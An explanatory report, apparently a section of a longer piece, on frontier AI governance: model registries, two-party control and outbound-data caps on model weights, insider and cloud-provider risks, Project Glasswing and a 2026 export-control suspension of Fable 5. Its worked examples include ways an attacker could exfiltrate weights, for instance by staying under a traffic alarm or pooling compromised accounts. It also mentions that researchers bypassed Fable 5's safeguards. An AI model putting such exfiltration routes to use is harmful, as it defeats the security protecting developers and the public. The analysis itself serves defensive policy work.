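Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules made for companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules and keep others out, Freedom Bunker reports. To avoid burdening small companies, Anthropic's June framework covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development.

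The EU's threshold has no such test. Reaching 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The maximum fine is also proportionally higher for small companies. It is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30% of it. Exempting small developers would solve this, but they can also build dangerous models.

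Reporting alone is probably a minor barrier for newcomers. McKernon and colleagues ask for information that any serious developer would have, and a large company with dozens of models would have more to report than a newcomer with one. A power to refuse approval burdens a newcomer more than a large company, because the newcomer may run out of money while waiting for an answer.

The registry would be hard to keep secret because rivals and spies would both want to read it. Hadfield and colleagues would keep it confidential, unlike the public database in the EU's draft law at the time. Leaving the weights out of the registry also limits what a thief could steal from it. But McKernon and colleagues would record how each developer protects its model, which would be useful to someone planning to steal the weights. A registrar could instead inspect those details at the developer's office and record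 only the result. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the registrar treats companies equally.

China's system shows how a government can use model approval for political control. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reports that providers must respect "core socialist values" and avoid content the authorities prohibit. Le Pogam makes a related objection to Amodei's essay, calling the regulator the plan's single point of failure because the essay includes no checks on the regulator's officials.

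One reply is that governments already pressure AI companies without a proper law. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the US has relied on powers that were not designed for advanced AI and that give companies no due process. A statute could at least limit the grounds for refusing approval to specific dangers, such as biological weapons, and let companies appeal.

That answers only part of Le Pogam's objection. The Frontier Act would give the decision to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president, and a phrase like "imminent catastrophic risk" leaves a lot of room for judgement. Dual control would help if a court or an independent testing body also had to agree to a suspension, though the second approval could delay action in a real emergency. The law could let the secretary act alone to suspend training for a few days and require the second approval for a longer suspension.

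## How AI companies control who may copy or use a model

A state registry can record that a model exists, but the developer decides which of its staff can copy the weights and which customers can use the model. Anthropic has published rules for both, but they leave out many details.

### Two people for each request

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of its own safety and security rules. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "two-party control" over the model's weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period.

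Suppose Fellgate adopts the same rule and a thief steals an engineer's password. The thief still needs the engineer's security key and a colleague's approval. This is dual control, but the colleague may know little about the request beyond the stated reason, so a thief who writes "checking a corrupted file" might well get approval.

The report doesn't say how many employees can ask for access, who can approve it, how long a permission lasts, or whether an approved employee can download the weights or only run the model. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a thief could use a list of approvers to choose whom to bribe. Knowing how long permissions last would probably help a thief less. Anthropic also says it is still reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls", but doesn't say whether any of them apply to the weights.

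Anyone who can edit the software that enforces the second approval could remove that requirement. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some changes to its security code, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

OpenAI said in October 2023 that only it and Microsoft held the weights of its unreleased models, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The statement doesn't cover who inside those companies can approve access.

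### Limits on outgoing data

Two-party control works only if the thief has to request access. It doesn't stop someone who breaks into the servers through a software flaw, or two employees who work together. Anthropic therefore also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which helps because model files are so large.

Suppose Fellgate's model is a one-terabyte file. At one gigabit a second, a thief could send it out in about two hours. RAND (2024), which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, gives the example of a server limited to sending out 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, sending the file would take about 285 years.

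A thief wouldn't need the whole file, though. Models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in four bits instead of 16, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The full file | 1 TB | 285 years |
| All the weights, at four bits each | 250 GB | 71 years |
| A quarter of the weights, at four bits each | 62.5 GB | 18 years |

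Even 18 years is long enough to make the theft pointless, but some of RAND's other figures are less reassuring. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 such accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need almost 21 years to copy out the 250 GB version, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months. Together the accounts could send out 600 GB a year, or 60% of the original file, although RAND also suggests keeping the total below 1%.

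Servers that answer customers are harder to protect because they have to send out a lot of data. If Fellgate has 100,000 customers online and each receives 200 bytes of text a second, its servers send out 72 GB an hour. If an alarm goes off when traffic is 5% above normal, a thief could add 3.6 GB an hour without setting it off and would have the 250 GB version in about three days. So Fellgate would also need to check what the data is and where it is going. RAND suggests an interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's answer.

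Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in 2025 and gave no figures. It also said it expected the limits to become tight enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. Some of RAND's experts thought the whole approach was extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive.

The limits also don't protect secrets that fit in a short message. In a later report, RAND points out that research insights, unlike weights, can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

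### RAND's caps on access

RAND describes five levels of security for model weights. The third should stop most criminal hacking groups and insiders, and it sets limits on how many people can have each kind of access:

- at most 100 people can run their own code on the weights, subject to the output limit
- at most 50 can work with the weights directly, on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave
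- at most 20 can make copies

Nobody has permanent access, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. If Fellgate wants to copy its model to a new data centre in Portugal, several people must approve that particular copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. They must also agree on the number of copies in advance.

RAND's scheme goes further than the two-party rule as Anthropic describes it. Most people with approval still can't read the whole file, so a bribed researcher with a convincing reason for access would get only a small amount of data. The restrictions mainly hinder research. RAND acknowledges that popular software for finding faults in models, or for studying how they work internally, needs full access to the weights and would break these rules.

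Experts disagree about the caps. Some told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's fifth security level, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, was not achievable in 2024.

### Cloud staff and insiders

Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promises to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. But on 14 May 2025, the month the standard came into use, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders". Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

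The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Two-party control requires a second approval for these insiders' requests. This might still stop one of them from stealing the weights, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will.

Anthropic's models run in cloud companies' data centres, which complicates control over who can copy them. When Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, a critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have physical access to machines that hold the weights, and a commercial interest in a competitor's model. The critic argued that a theft ordered by an executive at one of them would be corporate espionage, which the policy covers, and thought such a theft unlikely but possible.

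Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that ASL-3 protections apply everywhere the company deploys its models, including clouds. A second employee said the policy did not cover the critic's scenario, and doubted that a cloud company would attempt it. This person had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and couldn't explain why the footnote was worded more broadly.

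Both replies could be true, since Anthropic can require the same controls at Amazon without promising that they would work against Amazon itself. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, partners must provide equivalent controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval before anyone gains access. But the critic seems to have the better case on the wording, because the footnote is attached to "internal employees", which few readers would take to include an engineer at a Google data centre.

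Better hardware would do more to protect model weights than better wording. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which Apple relies on in Google's data centres, was the next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Physical attacks on server processors in 2025 suggest that it would not stop a determined data-centre owner. This still matters because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists all three cloud companies as sellers of its newest general model.

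### Project Glasswing

Customers use a model over the internet without receiving its weights, so companies control customer access separately from who may copy the weights. Anthropic used to sell its best models to almost anyone, but in April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was concerned such a model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

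Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so open-source projects with little money could take part.

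Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on 2 June 2026, including power, water and healthcare companies (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations where an attacker compromising their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The organisations had to meet security requirements before joining, but the announcement does not list those requirements.

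These criteria make sense for protecting as many people as possible, but they favour large organisations. A small hospital that writes its own software would have to wait for its suppliers to fix their software. Several launch partners are also Anthropic's suppliers or competitors. That may be unavoidable, since they write much of the world's software, but it gave them early use of a model that other competitors could not buy.

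### General release and an 18-day suspension

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards a general release would need, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its new safeguards as robust enough. Testing may have finished in between, but Anthropic did not explain the change in either announcement.

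Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to Glasswing partners on the same day. In Fable 5, separate AI systems check each request. If a request appears to concern hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic now let most customers use the model but restricted what they could do with it, whereas before it had kept them from using it at all. Only vetted partners could use it for advanced security work.

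Three days later, the US government issued an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those on Anthropic's staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

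The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that the order's standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company's tests later confirmed that weaker models could find the flaws, but it still blocked the technique, even though this meant refusing more harmless requests.

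In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organisations at around 100. The controls ended on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

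Vetted organisations can now apply for access instead of waiting for Anthropic to choose them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one programme for security teams and another for life scientists.

### What an outsider can check

A customer can see which models are on sale, whether an application succeeds and when an older model has answered a request. Anyone could see that Fable 5 was unavailable in June. Outsiders can see very little of the controls on the weights. They can't tell how many people have access, how often approvers refuse requests or how much data can leave the servers.

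Anthropic holds several security certifications, some of which required audits. These are evidence of generally sound security, but the public can't tell from them how well two-party control works. Earlier audits of the ASL-3 design produced "important suggestions", which the 2025 report doesn't describe. The managers of the internet's root key publish their scripts, logs and video. A company guarding weights could not safely publish all of that, but it could publish the number of requests and refusals each quarter without helping a thief much.

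### Company rules and government orders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls itself a "voluntary framework". It says the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". For some more dangerous capabilities, it recommends security at roughly RAND's fourth level, which is designed to stop most state-backed hackers. It presents this as advice for the whole industry and says Anthropic cannot commit to following it alone, because a careful developer might fall behind while less careful ones set the pace. This concern is fair, but it also supports a law that binds all developers.

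A company can write detailed rules quickly because it knows its own systems. It can also relax them quickly without a regulator's agreement, as Anthropic did with the footnote on insiders. By contrast, Anthropic couldn't ignore the June order, but the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The order also divided users by nationality, which the company had no way to check. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need nationality checks.

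For a few days at the end of June, organisations needed approval from both Anthropic and the Commerce Department to use Mythos 5. This amounted to dual control over customers, though nobody had planned it and no statute set the criteria. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but it complained that the June order had not gone through a transparent process set out in law.

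Informal pressure is harder to classify. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Although this was a request, not an order, it is difficult to refuse a government that can take a competitor's product off the market in an evening.
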